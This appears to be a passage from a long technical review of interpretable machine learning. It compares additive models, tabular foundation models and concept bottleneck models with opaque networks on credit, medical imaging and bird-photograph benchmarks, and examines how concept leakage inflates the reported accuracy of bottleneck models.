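Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits the argument to noisy problems. Recognising a chair in a photograph isn't noisy, because the same photograph always has the same label. She accepts that very complex neural networks dominate problems like this, and that the Rashomon effect may be weaker for them.

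### Additive models

Breiman believed in the trade-off, and wrote in 2001 that accurate prediction generally requires complex methods. Rudin thinks he was considering the wrong simple models. These were linear models and CART, a 1984 decision-tree algorithm that chooses one split at a time without optimising the tree as a whole. A linear model has to change the risk score by the same amount for every year of age, but the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off.

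A generalised additive model (GAM) can follow such a curve. It computes

score = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ),

where *b* is a constant, each *x* is a column and each *f* is a curve learned from the data. A reader can plot the curve for age and see how many points the model adds or subtracts at 25 or at 60. *Compositional Function Networks* (2025) describes two modern ways to learn the curves. An explainable boosting machine builds each curve by gradient boosting, which adds many small corrections one after another. A neural additive model trains a separate small neural network for each column. The second is a neural network that people can read completely, because no column's network receives any other column.

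The restriction lowers accuracy when columns matter in combination. In the exclusive-or game, each coin has only two values, so a curve is no more flexible than a weight, and an additive model also can't exceed 75%. Designers can add terms for pairs of columns, which readers see as heatmaps. One pair term solves the exclusive-or game, but pair terms are not enough if the label depends on whether an odd number of the three coins are 1. Only experiments can show how often real tables contain such patterns. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes GAMs as still competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones.

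Additive models are a strong choice among interpretable methods. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real tables. The best at predicting numbers were explainable boosting machines, which are additive models, and symbolic regression, which searches for a compact formula.

*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that additive models with similar accuracy can learn noticeably different curves from the same data. A curve for age shows exactly how one model uses age, but another equally accurate model may use it differently.

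### A stronger opaque rival

For years, the strongest models for table data were ensembles of boosted decision trees, such as XGBoost and CatBoost, which add up the outputs of hundreds of trees. Neural networks have since caught up. TabPFN and other tabular foundation models are trained in advance on huge numbers of synthetic tables. They can then read the labelled rows of a new table and predict the labels of the other rows without adjusting their weights. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) notes that researchers understand very little about how these networks compute their predictions.

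*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 classification datasets. TabPFN scored 0.854 on average and XGBoost 0.828, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.010 to 0.047 for the difference. XGBoost is no longer the best opaque model, so an interpretable model that matches it may still be less accurate than TabPFN.

The most detailed recent figures are for credit. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested 33 methods on 14 loan datasets with between 1,000 and 532,428 rows. On average, 22% of borrowers defaulted, so a model that always predicted repayment would be right 78% of the time but useless. They therefore used the AUC, the probability that a model gives a random defaulter a higher risk than a random non-defaulter. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On seven other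 datasets, they predicted what share of a defaulted loan the bank would lose and measured *R*², the share of the variation that a model explains.

| Model | Predicting default (AUC) | Predicting size of loss (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic or linear regression | 0.715 | 0.343 |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | 0.487 |
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | 0.537 |

Out of 1,000 random pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter, TabPFN-3 ranks about 50 more correctly than logistic regression does. It did better on all 14 datasets. The linear model does much worse at predicting the size of the loss. In many of these portfolios, the bank recovers either nearly everything or nearly nothing, which is hard to fit with a weighted sum.

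These results fit poorly with the strongest version of Rudin's view. In August 2026 she told Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, that data on loans, criminal risk and many healthcare problems are too noisy to support complex models. She also said that she and her collaborators had shown "under very general conditions" that simple models will do as well as complex ones when there is noise. The 2023 paper is less confident and describes the evidence for a central link as mostly experimental. In 2025 she had also written that complex neural networks haven't made progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". Loan default is a noisy problem, and a complex neural network now leads on it, although its margin over boosted trees is small.

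Baesens and colleagues ran another experiment that supports part of her argument. They took six large datasets and removed more and more of the defaults, so that the models had less and less to learn from:

| Share of borrowers who default | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| 0.25% | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.718 |

With plenty of defaults, CatBoost is well ahead of logistic regression. With very few, it falls slightly behind, as one would expect if the data can no longer support a complex model. TabPFN-3 still leads by 0.029. One possible reason, among several that Baesens and colleagues mention, is that it learned useful regularities from other tables during training. Rudin's argument is about how much complexity a dataset can support, and a pretrained network doesn't have to learn everything from that dataset.

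The 0.05 gap in AUC probably overstates how much accuracy an interpretable model loses in credit scoring. Baesens and colleagues did not test any additive models, rule lists or optimised scoring systems, so the gap measures only the loss from using a plain weighted sum. They also compressed the widest tables into at most 99 mixtures of the original columns. These mixtures have no plain meaning, whereas Rudin's claim is about meaningful columns. Their paper also cites credit studies in which additive models and interpretable trees often lose little accuracy.

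The ranking also depends on the measure. Averaged over the 14 datasets, logistic regression predicted the overall default rate to within 0.1 percentage points. TabPFN-3 predicted too low a rate on every dataset, by 1.4 points on average. This error matters little to a lender who only needs to rank applicants, but a bank that uses the model to estimate its total losses would have to correct its predictions first.

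### When the columns are the weak point

COMPAS uses many more factors than the three-rule list, but in the other comparisons the competing models started from the same columns. With other kinds of data, someone has to design the columns first, and their choice of columns can matter more than the model. In *Protein structural superfamily classification using hand-crafted and language model features*, Machingal, Busi and colleagues studied this by sorting protein domains, the compact units that make up a protein, into 45 superfamilies, or groups of related domains.

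They compared nine sets of columns, using the same kind of linear classifier each time. Some sets were hand-crafted properties that a biologist can interpret. Others were embeddings, lists of individually meaningless numbers that a protein language model computes from a sequence. Since few domains belong to any one superfamily, they scored each classifier by averaging the share of members it recognised and the share of non-members it rejected. Guessing would score 50% on this measure.

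The best embeddings scored between 90% and 99%, beating the hand-crafted columns by 8 to 21 points. Every classifier was linear, so a simpler classifier can't explain the gap. Either the hand-crafted columns left out information about the superfamily, or they contained it in a form that a weighted sum can't use. A more flexible model might fix the second problem, but no rule list or additive model built on the same columns could fix the first, which resembles an incomplete concept set.

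Better columns closed much of the gap. Machingal and colleagues designed a set that describes which amino acids touch in the folded protein and how far apart they are along the chain. It scored about 88%, and for two superfamilies it let them recover known structural features, such as characteristic contacts between distant parts of the chain. The comparison is uneven, though, because the new columns require the protein's three-dimensional structure, while the language model was trained on a large collection of other proteins.

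## Knee X-rays and bird photographs: one method, two different costs

Unlike a table, an X-ray or a photograph has no named columns, so a concept bottleneck model must detect its concepts before it can use them. In 2020, Koh and colleagues tested how this affects accuracy by applying the same method to two datasets. They detected no loss of accuracy on knee X-rays, but found a loss of roughly 4 to 8 percentage points on bird photographs.

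### The two datasets

The X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), which collects images and clinical data from people with knee osteoarthritis or at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients, each showing one knee at one of five visits over four years. They put 21,340 observations in the training set and 11,320 in the test set, with no patient in both. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which radiologists assign from 0 to 4, with 4 being the most severe. The ten concepts are bone spurs at four places in the knee, hardening of the bone (sclerosis) at the same four places, and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides.

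Two decisions made these concepts fit the label better. Radiologists had scored most of the findings only in participants with a grade of at least 2 in one knee at some visit. The researchers assumed that everyone else had none of these findings, so the concepts could not separate most grade-0 knees from grade-1 knees. They therefore merged the two grades, giving a scale from 0 to 3. They also dropped eight rare findings, such as cysts, because the network had too few examples to learn them and including them made the predicted grades worse.

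The bird dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, or about 59 per species. Crowdworkers with no expertise in birds marked 312 yes-or-no attributes, with one worker per annotation. They often disagreed, for example about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues settled this by majority vote within each species. If workers marked more than half of the crows as having black wings, every crow in the training data was labeled as having black wings. Koh and colleagues then kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species had. The vote removes much of the disagreement, but it mislabels some birds, such as females and young birds that look different from adult males, and photographs where the wings are out of sight.

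### Three ways to train the same model

As before, *g* is the concept detector, *f* the label predictor and *x* the image. Let *c* be the true concepts and *y* the true label. *L*_C is the error on the concepts, added up over all of them, and *L*_Y is the error on the label. Each scheme minimises a sum over the training examples:

- **Independent:** *g* minimises *L*_C(*g*(*x*), *c*), and *f* separately minimises *L*_Y(*f*(*c*), *y*), so *f* learns from true concepts.
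- **Sequential:** *g* is the same, but *f* then minimises *L*_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*), so it learns from the detector's scores.
- **Joint:** *f* and *g* together minimise *L*_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ*L*_C(*g*(*x*), *c*).

With independent training, the label predictor encounters the detector's mistakes only at test time. Sequential training lets it learn to discount a concept that the detector often gets wrong. Joint training also lets the label error change the concept scores. The researchers chose λ on held-out data by picking the model with the most accurate label predictions among those that still detected the concepts well. They used λ = 1 for the knees and λ = 0.01 for the birds, and the smaller value leaves more room for leakage.

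They compared these models with three opaque baselines. The first, the standard model, has the same layers as the joint model but no concept loss. The second also removes the narrow layer. The third, the multitask model, learns to predict the concepts as a side task but can use everything in its last layer to predict the label, so it gets the same extra training labels as a bottleneck model without having to predict the label from the concepts alone.

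### The results

For the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues treated the grade as a number and measured the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and true grades. For the bird photographs, they measured the share that the model assigned to the wrong species. The margins are two standard deviations across repeated training runs.

| Model | Knee grade (RMSE) | Bird species (error rate) |
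|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 ± 0.024 | 24.0% ± 1.2 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 24.3% ± 0.6 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 19.9% ± 0.6 |
| Standard | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 17.5% ± 0.8 |
| Standard, no narrow layer | 0.443 ± 0.008 | 17.3% ± 0.3 |
| Multitask | 0.425 ± 0.010 | 16.2% ± 0.2 |

On the knee X-rays, the joint model's lead is 0.023 over the standard model but only 0.007 over the multitask model, and the smaller lead is within the noise. On the bird photographs, the joint model is 3.7 percentage points less accurate than the multitask model, and the sequential model is 8.1 points less accurate.

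A bird model that people can correct loses more than 3.7 points of accuracy. When the researchers replaced predicted attributes with true ones, the independent and sequential models improved but the joint model didn't. They got corrections to work in a joint model by passing probabilities to the label predictor instead of raw scores, but its error rate before any correction rose to 22.4%, 6.2 points above the multitask model's. The knee models didn't have to lose accuracy to be correctable. Correcting just two findings reduced the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

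The bird result also depends on the test photographs. In another experiment, Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species always appeared against one kind of background in training and a different kind in testing. The standard model's error rate was 62.7% and the joint bottleneck's was 48.2%. Species that share an attribute appeared against many backgrounds, so the background was a poor clue to the attribute. This experiment had no multitask baseline, so the extra labels may account for some of this lead too.

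### Why the costs might differ

The simplest explanation for the difference is how the labels were made. Radiologists use joint space narrowing, bone spurs and other findings to decide the knee grade, so a model that predicts those findings first and then the grade follows the same steps. The bird attributes, such as descriptions of the wings, came from crowdworkers and weren't used to decide the species. They are noisy, and they may omit or blur what distinguishes two similar sparrows.

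The tasks also differ in the amount of data, which might explain the result. The knee dataset has thousands of X-rays per grade, while the bird dataset has a few dozen photographs per species. If scarce data caused the accuracy loss on birds, the bottleneck model should fall furthest behind the standard model when data are scarcest. But when Koh and colleagues retrained the models on smaller samples, the joint model was slightly more accurate than the standard one with few photographs and fell behind only as the data grew. One would expect this pattern if the bottleneck limits overfitting but also excludes useful information.

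On the knee X-rays, the sequential model needed about a quarter of the data to match the standard model. That could be valuable in a hospital, where having a radiologist record ten findings on an X-ray they are already reading costs less than recruiting three more patients. But the comparison doesn't include the multitask model, so it doesn't show whether the model needed less data because of the bottleneck or because of the extra labels.

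The number of concepts probably doesn't explain the difference. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports that on several image datasets, including one of skin lesions, accuracy always rose when each decision could draw on more concepts. By that measure, the bird model, with 112 attributes, should have had the advantage.

Noise is harder to dismiss. Koh and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which the concepts are weighted sums of the inputs plus noise, and the label is a weighted sum of the concepts plus more noise. They compared how far an independent bottleneck and a standard model each exceed the lowest possible squared error. With a great deal of data, the bottleneck's excess divided by the standard model's is at most

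((*k*/*d*)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where *k* is the number of concepts, *d* the number of inputs, and σ_C² and σ_Y² the variances of the noise in the concepts and the label. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and nine times as much noise in the label as in the concepts, the ratio is at most 0.11. If the concepts have nine times as much noise as the label, the limit is 0.90.

This could explain a gain in accuracy on the knee X-rays but not a loss on the bird photographs, because the ratio never exceeds 1 when there are fewer concepts than inputs. The analysis also assumes that the concept set is sufficient and that random variation in a concept changes the label, whereas a crowdworker's mistake doesn't change the species. It's also unclear whether the knee concepts were less noisy than the grades. Two radiologists graded each X-ray, with a procedure for settling important disagreements,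 but only one scored most of the findings. Noise in the grades could still hide a small loss of accuracy, because it makes differences between models harder to detect.

The remaining alternative explanation for the different results is the type of task. Predicting a knee grade of 1.4 instead of 1 is a small error, while a bird prediction is either right or wrong among 200 options. The 2020 experiment can't separate the effect of task type from the effect of where the labels came from, because the two datasets differ in both.

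### Clinical tests of the explanation

A result on prostate cancer shows that a bottleneck can match an opaque model on classification too. Pathologists grade this cancer by the shape of its glands, assigning each area of tissue a Gleason pattern of 3, 4 or 5. In *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025) trained a network to mark areas with descriptions such as "poorly formed glands". Each description belongs to one Gleason pattern, so a look-up table can replace the label predictor. They measured the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and annotated areas, divided by the sum of those areas. The network scored 0.713, compared with 0.691 for one trained directly on the patterns.

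Agreement between pathologists ranged from slightly worse than chance on some descriptions to very good on others. Mittmann and colleagues kept each pathologist's opinion by training on proportions, such as two votes for one description and one for another. In one comparison, using the majority vote instead of these proportions reduced the Dice score averaged over classes from 0.625 to 0.168. Noisy concepts therefore don't necessarily make a bottleneck less accurate, but handling the noise poorly can.

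Models with bottlenecks over standard radiological descriptors also slightly outperformed a baseline without them in *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound* (2024), with AUCs of 0.863 and 0.865 against 0.850. In both studies the opaque model learned from less detailed labels, as Koh's standard model did, so the bottleneck itself may not explain the small leads.

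Ma and Gilhuijs (2026), in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, applied one method to three cancer tasks whose labels have different origins. For breast masses and breast calcifications, the label is the recorded diagnosis. For lung nodules, it is the radiologists' own median rating of how malignant the nodule looks, and the concepts come mostly from ratings in the same dataset. They trained with concept labels for only 10% of patients, then replaced wrong concept predictions with true values:

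| Task | AUC with predicted concepts | AUC with corrected concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Breast masses | 0.825 | 0.836 |
| Breast calcifications | 0.767 | 0.801 |
| Lung nodules | 0.764 | 0.903 |

Correct concepts help most on the knee X-ray task, where radiologists supplied both the concepts and the label, as expected if the explanation is right. But the tasks also differ in their images and concept lists, so the comparison is only suggestive.

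Ma and Gilhuijs describe the diagnostic accuracy as close to that of opaque models, but for the breast masses, diagnostic accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model detects the concepts. A plain bottleneck, averaged over settings with concept labels for 0% to 20% of patients, had a diagnostic AUC of 0.819. Its average AUC for detecting the concepts was only 0.585, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The improved method raised the concept AUC to 0.716 but the diagnostic AUC only to 0.825. Most of the diagnostic information must have reached the label predictor without the concept scores matching the concepts they were named for.

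A bottleneck can lose accuracy even when the concepts determine the label, as it did in a study of sheep. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, predicted three levels of pain from 484 photographs of sheep faces. Their bottleneck has eight concepts from a veterinary pain scale, each describing a state of the ears, eyes or nose. For example, a flat ear counts as level 0, a rotated ear as level 1 and a flipped ear as level 2. The label is the highest level anywhere on the face. Anyone who knew the true states could work out every label, and a linear predictor can express the rule.

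Because 69% of the sheep are in no pain, a model that always answers "no pain" is 69% accurate. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán therefore used Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers that are correct, and *p*ₑ is the share that would be expected to be correct if the model gave each answer as often as it does now but ignored the image. A model that always answers "no pain" has a kappa of 0, and a model that predicts perfectly has a kappa of 1.

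| Model | Kappa | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 0.524 | 80.4% |
| Opaque model with attention to clinical phrases | 0.578 | 81.4% |
| Plain opaque model | 0.609 | 83.1% |

The bottleneck model's kappa is 0.054 or 0.085 lower, depending on which opaque model it is compared with. The results varied across the five test splits by about as much as these gaps, and only 24 photographs show severe pain, so the size of the loss is uncertain. But the task shows that a bottleneck can lose accuracy even with three classes rather than hundreds.

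The true states determine the label, so missing concepts can't explain the loss. Errors in detecting those states are a more likely cause. The network recognised flipped ears, which had 34 examples, only 32% of the time, and the most severe nose state occurred once in the dataset. Forcing the scores to match their names doesn't seem to have added to the loss. When Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán removed the concept labels from training, concept accuracy fell from 80% to 11%, but kappa stayed almost the same at 0.528.

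Interpretable models can lose a lot of accuracy on knee X-rays too when the detectors are poor. *Knee-xRAI* (Irfan, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) used 8,260 X-rays derived from the OAI and kept all five grades. Its interpretable model predicted the grade from 50 computed measurements of joint space, bone spurs and sclerosis alone. It reached a weighted kappa of 0.629, a measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A network that used both the measurements and the image reached 0.844. That network isn't a purely opaque baseline, but the paper cites earlier opaque networks that reached up to 0.83.

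Irfan and colleagues attribute the gap to the limited summary of the image rather than to interpretability itself. The results from their detectors support this reading. They had expert annotations for only 400 to 500 images per finding, and their sclerosis detector had an AUC of 0.61. Joint-space measurements alone achieved a kappa of 0.610, so bone spurs and sclerosis added very little. Koh and colleagues had concept values for all 21,340 training X-rays, although they had assumed many of the zeros. They had also merged the two grades that were hardest to separate.

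## An audit of the bird benchmark: how much of the accuracy the concepts explain

The jointly trained bottleneck model that Koh and colleagues tested on bird photographs was just 3.7 percentage points less accurate than the best opaque network. This gap is the accuracy lost by classifying birds through 112 named attributes only if the attribute scores contain no other information about the species. Later experiments, especially an audit from October 2026, suggest that the scores contain a great deal of other information.

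### Bottlenecks that barely narrow anything

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?*, retrained the knee X-ray models with a single clinical finding in the bottleneck, once for each of the ten findings. One finding says little about the overall grade, so these models should do badly. For comparison, they also trained a predictor on the true values of the findings. The errors (RMSE) were:

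| Model | One finding | All ten findings |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor on true findings | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |

The joint model hardly needed the other nine findings. With only the best one, its error was 0.44, the same as the standard opaque network's. The score for that finding must have contained much more information about the grade than the finding itself.

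This doesn't overturn the result on knees. The sequential model, whose detectors were trained without the grade, does as well as the joint one when it has all ten findings. The true findings also predict the grade far better than any network that works from the X-ray, so the list of findings is not what limits accuracy. The 0.16 looks somewhat better than it should, though. For some knees, Koh and colleagues assumed that unscored findings were absent. All of those knees had the lowest grade, so the assumption strengthened the link between findings and grade.

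Mahinpei and colleagues built an example that shows how a small loss of accuracy can mislead. Each input is a point in a plane divided into three regions, which serve as the concepts, and the boundary between the two labels cuts across them. A predictor that knows only the true region gets 74.5% of the labels right, and an opaque network gets 99.3%. A bottleneck model with separately trained detectors gets 95.9%, because its three soft scores together leak the point's approximate position. This model is only 3.4 points less accurate than the opaque network, but a predictor that knows only the regions is almost 25 points less accurate. Squeezing the scores into the range from 0 to 1 lowered the bottleneck's accuracy to 89.5%, although the concepts were the same.

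### One list per species

A further problem is that the bird labels are the same for every image of a species. Wah, Branson and colleagues took the attributes from a bird field guide website, as they describe in *Multiclass Recognition and Part Localization with Humans in the Loop*, and let crowdworkers mark each answer as a guess, as probable or as definite, or say that the body part wasn't visible. The majority vote by Koh and colleagues replaced these per-image labels with one list of 112 attributes for each species. Researchers still use these lists, for example in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). A second dataset in that paper, with 50 kinds of animal, also gives all images of one kind of animal the same attributes.

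No two bird species have the same list of attributes, so the list identifies the species. A network that recognises a crow from its head could fill in all 112 attributes correctly without looking at the wings. The per-species concepts also meet the formal definition of a sufficient set, since they determine the label. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) found that replacing all the predicted attributes with the per-species ones reduced the error on species to 0%. On a dataset of skin diseases, where experts had marked the concepts, correcting all of them still left an error of about 29%.

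The October audit, *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026), compared the two kinds of label across the whole dataset. The labels agree on about 82% of photograph-attribute pairs. Keeping only the answers that workers called definite removes nearly half of the pairs but raises agreement only to about 84%, so workers' uncertainty is not the main reason for the mismatch. In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw an attribute that the species list marks as absent.

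Some of these are mistakes by workers, but birds of the same species also differ. Shin and colleagues give the example of the black tern, which has black underparts in most photographs and white ones in a few. The model tends to identify a black tern with white underparts correctly only if it scores the underparts as black. A user who corrects that score to white can therefore make the model's answer wrong.

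Hidden parts of the bird cause a similar problem. In their intervention experiments, Koh and colleagues set an attribute to 0 if the photograph didn't show the relevant part. Shin and colleagues applied this rule to photographs for which the model had already predicted every attribute correctly, and its species error rose to more than seven times its original level.

High concept accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a model sees the concepts in the image. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models got about 97% of the per-species labels right, but a detector that exactly matched the crowdworkers' answers would get only 82%. A more careful observer might do better, but nobody can see the colour of a leg that is out of the picture, so a model that predicts it correctly must be inferring it from something else.

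### How far the true concepts go

Saralajew and colleagues next trained classifiers to predict the species from the workers' answers for the 112 attributes, without the image. They used a linear model, a small neural network and boosted decision trees, so that the result wouldn't be limited by too simple a model. The neural network did best, with 37.5% accuracy. Random guessing gets 0.5%, so the attributes are informative, but published concept bottleneck models often exceed 70% on the same task.

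They then looked for the source of the extra accuracy in a jointly trained concept bottleneck model and a concept embedding model (CEM). A CEM is a popular variant that gives each concept a vector of numbers as well as a score and predicts the label from the vectors. For each model they trained a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts the species from the concept scores alone. If the probe does worse than the model, the model may be using information that is missing from the scores.

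| Model | Training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on soft scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | per species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| CEM | per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Bottleneck | per image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| CEM | per image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

A probe that reads the CEM's scores falls 7 points short of the CEM's accuracy with per-species labels and 15 points short with per-image labels. The same kind of probe recovers nearly all of that accuracy when it reads the vectors instead, so the gaps aren't due to a weak probe. A user who inspects only the scores therefore misses part of the basis for the decision. The plain bottleneck's gaps are smaller, and may arise only because its label predictor was trained together with the detectors, while the probe was trained afterwards.

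A probe on the plain bottleneck's scores reaches 69% accuracy with per-species labels, compared with 37.5% with the workers' answers. Rounding the per-species scores barely changes the accuracy, because the pattern of zeros and ones already identifies the species. Saralajew and colleagues confirmed this for the CEM by rounding its scores and choosing the species whose list of labels differed from them in the fewest places, which was correct for 70.5% of the test birds. On average, the closest list differed from the rounded scores in only four of the 112 places.

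### Narrowing the detector's view

An attribute such as a brown head is visible in a small part of the photograph, but an ordinary image network lets every detector use most or all of it. Saralajew and colleagues restricted the view with BagNets, networks in which each feature depends on one small patch. At every position in the photograph, the network computes a vector for each concept and compares its direction with that of a learned vector for the same concept. The concept's score is the best match anywhere in the picture:

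score = max over positions of cos(patch vector, concept vector).

They trained the detectors on per-species labels, froze them, and trained a linear probe to predict the species from the 112 scores. The scores are the probe's only input, so its accuracy measures how much they reveal about the species. The photographs are 224 by 224 pixels.

| What a detector can see | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
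|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | concepts only | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | concepts only | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | concepts only | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | concepts only | 76.2% | 16% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | concepts and species together | 70.6% | 55% |

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the first row comes from outside a local patch. They compare the 43% with the 37.5% that the workers' answers support, and suggest that the restricted scores contain about as much information as the annotated concepts.

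The fall from 72% to 43% is hard to interpret, however, because smaller patches also hide legitimate evidence, such as the shape of a wing. Concept accuracy drops by only 5.4 points, but with 112 attributes that is about six more errors per photograph, and Shin and colleagues found that species errors rise steeply with the number of wrong attributes. Saralajew and colleagues also acknowledge that replacing the network may change more than the size of the patch. The two sides of the comparison with 37.5% also use different labels. When Saralajew and colleagues trained the 33-pixel model on per-image labels, its scores supported only 25% accuracy.

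The last row is stronger evidence because it uses the same network and patch size as the second. Training on the species as well raises species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowers concept accuracy by almost 20 points. Better detection of the attributes can't explain that gain, so training must have put information about the species into the scores, making them less accurate measures of the attributes they are named after.

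In *The Ignorant Led by the Blind*, Branson, Van Horn and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern with an older method, which identified these 200 species from hand-designed image features. Accuracy was below 30% when they trained the attribute detectors separately and 43.4% when they trained them together to get the species right. A classifier that skipped the attributes reached 53.4%.

Saralajew and colleagues also suspected that the length of a network's internal vectors carries information about the species. When they fixed the lengths in a standard bottleneck model, species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. But every model in the table above ignores length, and the first still supports 72% accuracy, so a model can carry information about the species without using length.

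### Looking at the wrong part of the bird

Each BagNet score comes from one small, known patch, so we can check which part of the image a detector responds to without a saliency map. Margeloiu and colleagues had already used saliency maps to find that the detector for wing pattern responded to the whole bird and the one for leg colour didn't respond to the leg. They cautioned, however, that saliency maps may be a poor tool for this purpose.

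Saralajew and colleagues measured how often that patch was centred within about 34 pixels of the right body part:

| Body part | Trained on per-species labels | Trained on per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With per-species labels, the detectors for bellies and wings respond mostly to the head, which is the best clue to the species. So even a local detector named for a wing colour can be detecting the species instead. This also weakens the case that the 43% model uses only the information its concepts describe. Per-image labels reduce the problem, but detectors for tails and legs remain poor.

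The last test works on any model. For each attribute that the labels marked as present, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part it describes and measured how far the attribute's score fell. The CEM's scores, which range from 0 to 1, fell by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than when the researchers blurred a random area. Yet blurring the body part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and someone looking at the scores would have seen almost no reason for those changes.

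Blurring lowered the 33-pixel model's scores, which run from −1 to 1, by 0.437. Most of the drop came from the head. Blurring the head lowered the scores for head attributes by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores for their attributes by 0.135.

The CEM is insensitive to missing evidence, as one would expect after training on per-species labels. These labels reward a detector for predicting a species' usual colour whether or not the photograph shows it.

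### What the reported cost measures

The coin game's breakdown shows how much these findings change the original bird result. The opaque network classified 83.8% of the birds correctly and the joint bottleneck 80.1%. If we take the 37.5% from the workers' answers as the accuracy of a flexible predictor on true concepts, the missing concepts lower accuracy by 46.3 points. Everything else about the bottleneck, including leakage, raises it by 42.6 points, which leaves the reported loss of 3.7 points.

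These numbers are only a rough guide, since they come from two different studies and noisy labels, but they show two ways an interpretable network can lose little accuracy. The concepts themselves may contain nearly everything the task needs, as the true findings seem to on the knee X-rays. Or the concept scores may let through most of the information an opaque network would use, so that they barely restrict the network. Accuracy on the label is the same in both cases, and so is accuracy on the concepts when they are labeled per species.

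A classifier can still be useful when the restriction does not bind. Saralajew and colleagues don't regard every gain from leakage as a defect, and they cite Espinosa Zarlenga's defence of leakage when the concept set is incomplete. They object to researchers crediting the accuracy to the concepts before checking where it came from. They recommend that papers also report the accuracy of a probe on the scores, the accuracy that the true annotations support and, where possible, a test of whether each detector uses the right part of the image. Their results show that correcting the scores is unreliable, but not how often a correction would fail, because they did not test interventions.

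### Whether 37.5% is too low

Saralajew and colleagues treat the 37.5% as the middle of a plausible range, not a ceiling. There are several reasons to think careful labels would support a higher figure. Workers had to label a reddish-brown belly either red or not red, while a detector can output a degree of redness. The classifiers also had only about 24 training photographs per species, which is few for learning how to combine 112 noisy answers. The attribute list is also incomplete. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023), annotators who could express how sure they were gave substantial weight to attributes that had been dropped when the list was cut from 312 to 112.

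The audit contains another hint that the per-image labels are noisy. Models trained on per-image labels agreed with the per-species labels 84% of the time, but with the per-image labels only 80% of the time. Individual workers' mistakes could have averaged out in training, but it is equally possible that the models were recognising the species and reporting its typical attributes.

Branson and colleagues show how much accuracy depends on the quality of the answers. When they simulated a user whose answers always matched the species' official attributes, eight yes-or-no questions could identify any of the 200 species. Performance was much lower with real crowdworkers' answers, though a model that had learned the workers' typical errors recovered much of the loss. Branson and colleagues used all 312 attributes, and their simulated user stopped as soon as the right species appeared, so the results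 aren't directly comparable with 37.5%. The official attributes also describe a typical member of the species, not the bird in the photograph.

Better labels would not necessarily help everywhere. Some workers marked body and tail attributes in photographs that showed only a head, and if they guessed well, their answers gave the classifiers information that labels limited to what was visible would leave out. On balance, the 37.5% is probably too low, but to find out by how much, several experienced birders would have to label each photograph. The figure would have to more than double with their labels before the named attributes could account for the bottleneck's 80.1%.

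## Incomplete concept sets and the channels added to repair them

The bird benchmark's per-species concept lists are formally complete, but few real concept lists are. To measure how gaps affect accuracy, researchers delete concepts from a complete list and retrain the model. The usual repair for an incomplete list is a side channel, which carries information the concepts don't cover to the label predictor alongside the concepts.

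### Taking concepts away

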